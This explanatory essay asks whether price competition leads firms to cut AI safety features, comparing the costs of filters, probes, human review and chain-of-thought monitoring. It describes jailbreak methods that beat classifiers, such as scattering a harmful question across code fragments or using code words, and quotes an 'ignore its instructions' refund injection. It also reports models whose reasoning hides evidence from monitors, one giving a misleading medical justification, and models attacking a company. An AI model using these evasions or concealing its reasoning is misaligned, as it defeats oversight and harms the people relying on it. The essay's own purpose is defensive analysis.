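# Are AI safety features the first costs cut under price competition?

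## The safety features in question and who can remove them

Companies that build or use AI models add protections to them. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to commit a crime, or a person may have to approve a transfer before the system moves money. Each protection takes computing power or staff time, causes delays, or wrongly turns customers away. Some writers on AI risk therefore expect competition to weaken these protections. A stronger version of the worry is that firms competing on price will cut them before any other expense.

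A shop might rent a language model to serve as a customer-service agent, meaning that the model can act through software tools as well as write replies. The shop sends each customer's message to the provider's servers and pays by volume. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a documentation page for programmers, illustrates this case with two short code samples. A shop that followed the company's advice would have four safety features in place.

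It gets refusal training with the model. This is training that makes a model decline harmful requests, so a customer who asks the support agent for a nerve-gas recipe should meet a refusal even though the shop never wrote a rule about nerve gas. In front of the model the shop can put a safety classifier, a separate model or small add-on that screens inputs or outputs and blocks or flags the harmful ones. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* draws a fuller version for an agent that issues refunds. The customer's message passes a relevance check, a small model that sorts safe from unsafe, a moderation service, and plain rules such as length limits, all before the agent can reach the refund tool. (The guide's sample attack is a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1000.)

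Monitoring means reviewing a system's actions, outputs or written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, during or after the work. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends monitoring agents by scoring the individual decisions and tool calls in their logs. An oversight hook is a point in the workflow where a person or program can inspect, approve or stop what the AI does. In the sample code, the programmer sets a "needs approval" flag on the tool that cancels orders. The model can still call the tool, but the run halts until the shop's software approves or rejects the call.

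In the samples, a safety feature's name also doesn't always match what it does. The check in front of the support agent looks for customers who want help with their maths homework. This limits the shop's bill more than it protects anyone's safety, and may well save more than it costs. The code that handles cancellations prints a notice that approval is required, then grants the approval in the next line without any human review. The code is only a demonstration, but a shop that copied it unchanged would have an approval step that never blocks anything.

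### Where each feature sits

Three kinds of organisation matter here, though one firm can be all three. A developer trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually for a narrower use. A deployer, like the shop, uses a model in a product or process.

Whether a provider or deployer can remove a safety feature depends on where it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that watch and control the system while it runs. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that make up the trained model, and refusal training works by changing them. The other safeguards are in ordinary software, either the provider's or the deployer's.

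| Feature | Where it sits | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's weights | The developer, and any fine-tuner or deployer who holds the weights |
| Provider's classifiers and monitoring | The provider's service | The provider; whoever runs the weights elsewhere simply goes without |
| Deployer's classifiers and monitoring | The deployer's own software | The deployer |
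| Oversight hook | Usually the deployer's own software | The deployer |

A shop that rents its model cannot remove the refusal training or the provider's filters. To get rid of them, it would have to change supplier or move to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and edit. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) made unprotected versions of four well-known open-weight models as a baseline for measuring the cost of safety training. It used abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress its tendency to refuse and leaves most of its abilities intact. Bengio and colleagues accordingly see fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard an open-weight model.

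Deployers often never add safety features to their own software, so there may be nothing to remove. OpenAI warns programmers that applications built on its models do not inherit the automatic review in Codex, its coding product, and that programmers must add their own. A change unrelated to safety can also weaken a feature. In OpenAI's toolkit, an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output check only for the agent that writes the final answer. Suppose the shop splits its one agent into a receptionist and an order clerk. The input check now covers only the receptionist, and unless someone attaches a check to the clerk's tools, the shop loses some protection without anyone deciding to save money on it.

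### Cost per task and the alignment tax

Providers generally bill a rented model by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost per task, which is everything the shop spends to get one acceptable result, including failed attempts, filters and human review. A model with cheap tokens that gets every third cancellation wrong can cost more per cancellation than a model with more expensive tokens that gets them right.

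The distinction matters because the four features add to costs in different ways. A classifier that is itself a language model uses extra tokens, while a person who approves cancellations adds wages and waiting time but no tokens. Refusal training adds no charge to the bill, but it costs the shop money through over-refusal, when a legitimate request is declined or blocked and a member of staff has to do the job or the customer gives up. A shop would therefore feel pressure to drop human approval if it compared suppliers on cost per task, but not if it compared them on token prices alone.

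Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for the performance, time or money lost by making a model safe. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the best case as no tax, in which the safe system loses no performance and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one.

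In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Development taxes are the researchers' time, computing power and paid human feedback needed for alignment. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike also proposed converting lost performance into a monetary cost by measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs during use to match the unaligned model. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

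Leike's division helps show what each party can gain by cutting safety features. The developer pays for development and delay before the first customer arrives, and a fine-tuner who later removes the refusals recovers none of that money. A fine-tuner or deployer can recover only the performance tax and the running cost of any filters and reviewers used with the model. A developer deciding how much safety work to do on its next model faces all of these costs.

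The tax can also influence which safety features developers choose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) predicts that developers will adopt a safety technique more readily if it is simple to implement and barely reduces general capability. It makes the case for its own method partly on those grounds, since the method adds synthetic text to the existing training data and needs no new algorithm. Competition of this sort would lead developers to favour safety features with a low tax over those with a high one, rather than drop safety features altogether.

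In principle the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that a safety measure makes a model more useful or cheaper to use, so a profit-seeker would adopt it anyway. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, gives as its main example reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. A commenter objected that whether the tax is negative depends on what the model is compared with. The method may be better than no such training, but the part that teaches refusal may still impose a tax compared with training on human ratings for helpfulness alone. The second comparison is the relevant one for a deployer deciding whether to keep refusals.

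### The selection argument

Safety features could disappear even if nobody dislikes safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes how this might happen in a story he labels speculative. Companies at first check their AI systems' work carefully, but after months or years with nothing to correct, oversight is "removed in the name of efficiency". Companies that keep it lose to those that have dropped it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that firms with strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage against firms willing to hand control to AI, perhaps unable to compete at all. This could happen without anyone planning it and without AI systems seeking power in a coordinated way.

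By this argument, shops that do not make a person approve each cancellation can charge a little less than those that do, or keep a little more profit to expand with. They grow, and their rivals copy them or shrink. If the approval step brings in no customers, it becomes rare, even if every shopkeeper sincerely thinks it is a good idea.

Hendrycks takes the conditions for such a process from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: variants must differ, the differences must persist from one generation to the next, and some variants must spread faster than others. (Here the ones that spread are the cheaper ones.) He justifies them with the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in frequency, and with only two variants the formula is short. Let *p* be the share of deployments that keep a feature, *k* the factor by which those deployments multiply in one round of competition,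 and *r* the factor for deployments without it. If every deployment sticks to its setting, the share changes in that round by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*k* − *r*) / *w*

where *w* is the average growth factor. The expression is zero if everybody keeps the feature or nobody does, and zero if the two kinds grow equally fast. To invent some numbers: if half of all shops start with the approval step and they grow only 95% as fast as the others, their share is about 37% after ten rounds and 7% after fifty. Small differences are enough, given time.

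The conditions hold better for some of the four features than for others. Deployers' own software varies a lot, since each deployer writes its own. Refusal training in rented models varies much less, because customers of one model typically share the same weights, so selection can act only between models or providers. A rule that binds everyone would remove the variation altogether, and Leike's prediction about competitive markets applies only if no universal standards are enforced.

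The persistence condition in Hendrycks's account is easy to meet because it requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, through copying or imitation. Software settings persist until someone changes them. But a new open-weight model normally comes with refusal training, so anyone who removed the last version's refusals has to remove them again.

The argument depends mostly on cheaper variants gaining market share. For that to happen, the saving has to be large enough to notice, and buyers or investors have to respond to it. Leike thought they would, because customers can switch between rented models so easily that even a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted than either. He pointed out that the products also differed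 in several other ways, so this is only a loose correlation.

The formula also doesn't require *k* to be smaller than *r*. Hendrycks uses web browsers as one example of evolution outside biology, and Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it had a reputation among them for being unstable and open to attack. Whether competition also works against less safe AI agents depends partly on the borne loss, the part of the damage from a safety failure that falls on the party deciding whether to keep the feature. A shop that pays for every wrongly cancelled order has a reason to keep its approval step, but it has much less reason to filter out harms to strangers.

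Hendrycks's historical evidence is also about something slightly different, the loss of transparency. He contrasts Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, whose rules people could inspect, with later systems that learn for themselves and that nobody can inspect in the same way. He concludes that developers gave up transparency for performance. That description seems fair, but transparency of this kind is not one of the four features, and developers gave it up to gain capability rather than to lower prices. He grants that there are economic incentives for safety but judges that the desire for performance outweighs them, without measuring either. Kulveit and colleagues make a forecast about much more capable systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, places their account among several that take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. The narrower claim about filters and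 approval steps does not need that assumption and can be checked against what firms do now.

### Cut at all, cut first, cut because of price

People who discuss the erosion of safety tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether anyone cuts these features is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer because some deployers never installed them. The question also has to be asked separately for each feature, since companies in a market could drop human approval and keep every classifier.

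The selection argument doesn't show whether firms cut safety features *before* other costs, because it applies to any expense that brings in no sales, whether a safety filter or an oversized model. The order presumably depends on how much each cut saves, how easy it is to make, and how soon customers notice. OpenAI tells deployers to build their prototype on the most capable model and then save money and time by switching to smaller ones wherever the results stay acceptable. A firm that does this cuts costs without removing its safety checks. Showing that safety goes first would require finding firms that dropped the checks while they could still have saved money in ways like this.

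Firms may remove safety features for reasons other than cost. In Hendrycks's story, managers drop oversight partly because nothing has gone wrong for a long time, which is a matter of trust as much as expense. Kulveit and colleagues include better and faster decisions among the advantages of handing over control. Bengio and colleagues note that a human in the loop is often too slow to be practical, and that reviewers tend to trust the system more than they should. A manager might therefore abolish an approval step because the staff approve everything. If price is the real reason, removal should be more common where margins are thin and should slow down when the feature gets cheaper, whereas a firm that no longer trusts its reviewers would drop them even if their wages were halved.

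## What each safety feature adds to the cost of a task

To compare the four features, it helps to write the cost per task as a formula:

*C* = (*m* + *f* + *r* · *h*) / *s*

where *m* is the cost of running the model for one attempt, *f* the cost of filters and monitors for one attempt, *r* the share of attempts that a person reviews, *h* the cost of one review, and *s* the share of attempts that end in an accepted result. Dividing by *s* accounts for the retries. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, whatever happened on the last one, the shop needs 1/*s* attempts on average, so a success rate of 80% means 1.25 attempts per accepted result.

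The shop pays its staff to review failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the cost of review affects which model it should rent. Suppose a person checks every attempt, at 50 cents each. One model costs two cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, and another is almost free but succeeds 70% of the time. Each accepted result costs about 58 cents with the first model and about 71 cents with the second. Without human review, the second model is far cheaper. A shop that drops review therefore saves the cost of the reviewers and can save more by switching to a cheaper, less reliable model.

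The formula understates the cost of over-refusal. A classifier that has blocked a question about pesticides will probably block it again, so retrying doesn't help, and it is simpler to count blocked work separately. A deployer that cares only about its own costs keeps a feature if

*c* + *b* · *v* < *p* · *L* + *g*

On the left are the costs: *c* is the running cost of the feature per task, *b* the share of tasks that are legitimate but blocked, and *v* what each of those costs the deployer. On the right, *p* is the number of incidents the feature averts per task, *L* is the borne loss from one incident, and *g* is the value of any extra successes, such as a wrong cancellation that a reviewer puts right. (Whether safety training also adds to *g* by making the model itself better is a separate question.)

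Because *L* leaves out harm to other people, a shop that follows the rule exactly will remove some features that are well worth having for everyone else.

### A worked example at Amazon's prices

Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from many developers, sells its safety filters separately from the models, so the two costs are easy to tell apart. The prices below come from *Model Pricing*, the price list of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as of August 2026.

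A support request might have 4,000 characters of input, mostly the customer's message and order history, and a 2,000-character reply. At four characters per token, that is 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The content filter costs $0.15 per 1,000 text units, and each text unit is up to 1,000 characters. If the filter checks both the input and the reply, the shop pays for six units, or $0.0009.

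| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Model cost per attempt | What the filter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.50 / $33.00 | $0.022 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (standard price from September) | $3.00 / $15.00 | $0.0105 | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.22 / $1.32 | $0.00088 | 102% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | $0.07 / $0.40 | $0.00027 | 330% |
| Gemma 3 4B | $0.04 / $0.08 | $0.00008 | 1,100% |

The filter costs the same whichever model it is used with. It adds a negligible amount to the cost of a task on Sol, doubles the cost on Luna, and costs eleven times as much as the model itself on Gemma. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, gives OpenAI's price for its September 2026 flagship as $10 and $50 per million tokens. At those prices, the same task would cost $0.035, and a filter at Amazon's price would add under 3%.

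The filter adds proportionally more to the cost of short messages, because AWS charges for a whole text unit even if the text is much shorter. A 100-character question with a 100-character answer uses two units, so the filter adds about 30% to Sol's price and costs about a hundred times as much as Gemma.

A deployer can also spend less on filtering without dropping it entirely. AWS makes each filter optional and charges only for those in use. Adding the filters for forbidden topics and sensitive personal information to the content filter would bring the example to $0.0024 per task, while filters that match fixed words or text patterns are free. One of Amazon's programming interfaces splits the content filter into two parts, at $0.07 for harmful content and $0.08 for attempts to manipulate the model. A deployer could save money by dropping the second part, or by paying a model to do the filtering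 instead. GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI built to check text against a written policy, costs $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Processing the exchange and a 1,000-token policy and generating a 200-token response would cost about $0.0002, less than a quarter of the flat fee.

Filter prices can also fall sharply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% price cut for the content filter, which implies an earlier price of $0.75 per 1,000 text units. At that price, the filter would have added about 20% to the cost of the example on Sol instead of 4%. The price cut let customers save on the filter without removing it.

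Human review costs far more. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and takes one minute per request, *h* is $0.50, which is about 23 times the price of Sol's work and more than 550 times the price of the filter. Even reviewing one request in 23 would cost the shop about as much as Sol does. The software for collecting human judgements is also expensive by comparison. For human evaluation of models, AWS charges $0.21 per completed task when the customer supplies the workers, excluding their wages.

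If the filter averts one incident per million tasks and blocks nothing legitimate, the shop spends $900 on filtering for every incident averted, so the filter pays for itself once an incident costs the shop more than $900. At the same rate, having a person review every task at 50 cents pays for itself only if an incident costs the shop more than $500,000. But a person who approves refunds may catch far more than one mistake per million tasks. If the reviewer catches one serious mistake per thousand tasks, the threshold falls to $500.

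Wrongly blocked requests can cost more than the filter's fee. If the filter blocks one legitimate request in 2,000, and an employee spends ten minutes ($5) on each, this adds $0.0025 per task. The break-even loss rises from $900 to $3,400, mostly because of staff time rather than Amazon's prices.

The shop is also unlikely to know *p*. If it handles 10,000 requests a month, an incident that occurs once per million requests will happen about once every eight years. In the meantime, the shop pays $9 a month and sees no evidence that the filter does anything.

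The $900 threshold is the same for every model in the table. A deployer that followed the rule would ignore the percentages, since dropping the filter saves $0.0009 per task on both Sol and Gemma. But competition makes the percentages matter. Dropping the filter cuts the combined bill for model and filter by about 4% for a business on Sol, which a rival might not notice, and by 92% for a business on Gemma. If that bill is most of what the Gemma business spends, it can then undercut any competitor that kept the filter. If businesses spend mostly on staff, premises or advertising, neither saving will make much difference to their prices.

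### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

Amazon's flat fee is a retail price and a poor guide to how much computing a filter needs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on the computing needed for its Constitutional Classifiers. These screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant especially to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

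The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic text generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

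For a deployer, the second cost could easily be larger. If those figures applied to the support request on Sol, and the provider passed on the full computing cost, the shop would pay about half a cent more per task. If staff had to handle every refused request, at $5 each, refusals would cost the shop another 1.9 cents per task.

The next version was developed in three steps and ended up cheaper, although the first step raised the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that the original classifiers missed. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. Or the attacker could have the model answer using code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question.

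Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together as the model writes the answer. In tests with people paid to break the system, this cut serious vulnerabilities per attempt by more than half. But it also raised computing costs by 50%, because it replaced the small model in the old output classifier with a larger one that read everything.

The second step was a cascade. A cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones to a more accurate and expensive classifier. As a flag from the first classifier only leads to a second look, it can afford many false alarms. If the first stage costs *c*₁, the second *c*₂, and a fraction *q* of traffic goes on to the second, the total is

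*c*₁ + *q* · *c*₂

In Anthropic's system, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. With *c*₂ set to 1, the cost is 0.33 + 0.10. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so any further saving had to come mainly from it. This version needed 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier on its own. A factor of three came from a newer model and better engineering, which made the second classifier itself cheaper, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the cascade.

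The third step replaced the first classifier, which already took little compute, with a linear probe, which takes almost none. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score, here for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only this weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

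An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, suggested that such cheap monitors could work. They compared several ways of reusing the main model's computations to detect requests about biological weapons. Their probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier did slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to computing costs. They gave the probe's own cost as 0.1%, but only as an illustration, because the real figure depends on confidential details of the model. They did not test the probes against direct attacks, and warned that probes might withstand them less well than separate classifiers.

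The 2026 system did go through such attacks. Its probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the results of both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. Their comparison of the four systems gives computing use relative to the older two-classifier design, which is set at 100.

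| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that extra computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. The computing figure fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. But when the researchers measured the old design again, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop in refusals came before the three steps. The last step refused more traffic than the cascade did, and the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions. A company that sells a chemistry tutor might therefore see many more blocked requests than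 the average suggests.

These are all the developer's own figures, and they present the system favorably in some ways. The 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The second-stage classifier costs the same whichever model it guards, so it would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small model. The figures cover only running costs and exclude training the classifiers and the more than 1,700 hours people spent attacking the final system. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in "shadow" mode, when the system ran alongside real traffic but didn't decide what users saw. But that rate counts every refused request, and some of those were presumably harmful, so the share of legitimate work blocked may be lower.

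Even if the true overhead were several times higher, it would still be small compared with the original 23.7%. Anthropic had a strong reason to cut that cost and did so by redesigning the feature. The new system was also harder to break than the old one. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability and no single jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

The shop can't do the same thing. A probe needs the model's activations, which only whoever runs the model can see. A developer can therefore filter its own service very cheaply, as can a firm that hosts an open-weight model and has the skill to train a probe. A deployer that rents a model and wants its own filter has to buy one like Amazon's or run a second model. So the businesses with the smallest budgets may well face the highest relative cost for filtering.

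### The monitorability tax

Filters mostly screen for harmful content. One of the best places to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as cheating on a task or hiding a mistake, is its written reasoning. Many current models write a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer, and a second model can read it.

This kind of monitoring adds the cost of having a monitor read everything and the cost of generating enough reasoning for it to read. The reasoning can cost much more than the monitor. Providers usually charge for reasoning as output, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning on GPT-5.6 Sol would add $0.066 to the support request, three times the cost of the rest of the task. Halving that reasoning would save more than 35 times as much as removing the content filter.

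*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, tested how much protection a deployer might lose this way. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it lets through. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. In one test, the model was given a coding task that was impossible to do honestly, so if its code passed the checks, it must have cheated. The test measured whether the monitor could detect this from the model's reasoning.

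Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Deployers can often choose how long a model reasons, so a deployer that shortens the reasoning to save money also weakens its monitoring, perhaps without realising it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, calls the cost of avoiding this a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match or nearly match a large model that reasoned only briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needed more computing in total and was sometimes slightly less capable. In the formula, *m* goes up and *s* may go down slightly.

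The shop pays prices rather than computing costs, so its tax could look quite different. GPT-5.6 Luna's tokens cost 1/25 as much as Sol's on Bedrock. If Luna could do the support work well enough by reasoning five times as long, it would be cheaper and easier to read, assuming the result carries over to these two models. But customers would wait longer, and OpenAI left waiting time out of the comparison. The evidence is also thin because the researchers trained each model only once, one model didn't fit the trend, and they measured ability on mathematics, science and programming tasks close to those in the training.

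Follow-up questions may be a cheaper way to get reasoning to monitor. In results it describes as preliminary, OpenAI found that asking the model questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", made monitoring more accurate, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, and its direct answer was less informative. A deployer could ask only when something looked wrong, much as the cascade runs its expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

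Nine months later, monitorability got worse in a commercial product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning is shorter and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and Astra more often writes almost no reasoning. Most of the gap, but not all of it, disappears when the models' reasoning is the same length. In one test, a patient's own opinion swayed Astra's diagnoses, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

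OpenAI's results show that Astra's reasoning is shorter and that this makes monitoring harder, but they don't establish that a length penalty or a cost target shortened it. Pressure to save tokens is a plausible cause, since Guan and colleagues had warned that penalising long reasoning during training could teach a model to leave out anything it doesn't need for the answer.

Another explanation is that Astra needs to write less. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve without written reasoning, judging difficulty by how long the problem would take a person. The results in OpenAI's system card are 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. If this explanation is right, monitoring may get harder as models improve, even if nobody is trying to save money. Shorter reasoning would still be cheaper for customers, who would have little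 reason to ask for more.

Astra's design raises a further suspicion that savings are weakening safety features. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", in which text passes through the same block of the network several times before the model writes anything. In studies of this method, models matched the performance of standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. But the model does some of its reasoning in these passes without putting it into words. This would be a clear case of such a saving, and it comes as business customers are complaining about their AI bills.

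It also hasn't been shown to cause Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and some of his colleagues responded that the company had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. The system card also reports a sharp rise in Astra's ability to control what its reasoning reveals, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture didn't cause it. Outsiders can't easily check this. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were more worried about what competitors would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

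OpenAI also spent more on monitoring at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that it now monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". This change followed an incident in July in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident made both *p* and *L* in the keep-or-remove rule much easier to imagine. OpenAI added an expensive safety feature even as its newest model made that feature less effective, which doesn't fit a simple story about companies cutting safety to save money.

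### Which features the costs predict will go first

If deployers considered only running costs, they would remove human review first, then flat-fee filters on cheap models, then probes, and refusal training last. The table uses the support request on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the extra reasoning.

| Feature | Saving per task from removing it |
|---|---|
| Human review of every task | $0.50 |
| Human review of one task in 100 | $0.005 |
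| Content filter at a flat fee | $0.0009 |
| Linear probe, at the illustrative 0.1% | about $0.00002 |
| Refusal training | nothing |

Human review is by far the most expensive safety feature, and its cost is the least likely to fall, since a cheaper model doesn't make a reviewer's time cheaper. But which features a company cuts first also depends on how much each one benefits the company, which makes the order less certain. A shop acting only in its own interest could sensibly keep the 50-cent review for large refunds and drop a filter that costs less than a tenth of a cent but mostly protects other people.

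The shop could also easily reduce human review without ending it. A cheap classifier could choose which requests a person sees, and reviewing one in 100 would cut the cost from 50 cents to half a cent. This may be a more likely first step than ending review, because it saves 99% of the money and the shop doesn't have to announce that it has ended human oversight. How much safety is lost depends on how well the classifier picks the requests that need review.

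For filters, it depends on what else the shop could cut. On Sol, the filter is a poor place to look for savings. Moving to GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, would save $0.0132 per task, nearly 15 times as much as dropping the filter, and AWS also offers some models at half price to customers who can wait for their results. A shop on Sol that wanted to cut costs should try these first. On Gemma there is hardly anything cheaper to switch to, and the filter is 92% of the remaining bill. If price competition does lead firms to cut safety first, it should happen mostly among businesses that have already moved to the cheapest models. (Whether deployers really behave this way is a question for evidence about deployers, and price lists can't settle it.)

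Probes should last longer, since removing them saves almost nothing. A provider could still drop them if they blocked too many customers, or if it changed its model and didn't train new ones. It is harder to predict what will happen to monitoring of written reasoning. The monitor itself may survive for years while the reasoning it checks gets shorter. As the example showed, shorter reasoning saves enough money that a deployer would be tempted to cut it long before they were tempted to drop the filter to save its fee.

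Refusal training comes last because removing it saves nothing per token. Removing it may raise costs for a business that rents its model, because the business would have to pay for hosting the edited version. AWS hosts customers' own versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, for about $6.86 per hour of use. The example task would cost $0.000225 on Ministral 8B, a model of similar size that AWS rents by the token. At those prices, the business would need to run about 30,000 such tasks an hour before its own version became cheaper.

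This changes if the model refuses a lot of legitimate work. If each refused request takes $5 of staff time, a refusal rate of 0.018%, or about one request in 5,500, costs the shop as much as the content filter. Most shops' customers will rarely ask about anything a model would refuse. But a company that tests other firms' computer security, or answers a hospital's questions about poisons, could lose far more, and for such a company refusal training might be the first safety feature cut.

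## Whether safety training makes a model more useful

Refusal training came last in the order of likely cuts because removing it saves nothing per token. If safety training also raises the share of attempts that succeed (*s* in the cost formula), a business that removes it pays more for each accepted result, which gives it a stronger reason to keep the training under price competition.

The essayists who argued in 2024 for a negative alignment tax think this has already happened. They point to GPT-4, which is both safer and far more useful than GPT-4-base, the raw model OpenAI started from. The leading developers have all adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the essayists suspect they did so to stay competitive rather than because they worried about catastrophe. The essayists also think that rewarding each step of the model's reasoning made OpenAI's o1 better at solving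 problems and four times better on a jailbreak test. This example is weaker because, as a commenter pointed out, OpenAI's public documents don't show whether it trained o1 that way.

The essayists claim that a good technique can improve both a model's performance and its safety, though a developer may still have to choose between a little more of one and a little more of the other. Two papers from 2022 supply most of the measurements behind this claim.

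### What human feedback did for GPT-3

A base model only continues text. When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments, while the tuned version wrote the story.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI produced that version, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give answers that scored well.

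Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

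The alignment tax was negative here, because people preferred the output of a model a hundred times smaller, which also costs far less to run. The final training run for the largest model used under 2% of the computing that went into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on this kind of alignment was more cost-effective than spending on a bigger model.

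Scores also fell on standard tests that looked little like customers' requests. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt. Each test has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback only | Human feedback plus ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
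| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

To repair the model, the researchers mixed ordinary text, of the kind GPT-3 first learned from, back into the final stage of training. Raters liked the answers just as much. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the repaired model (last column) matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP.

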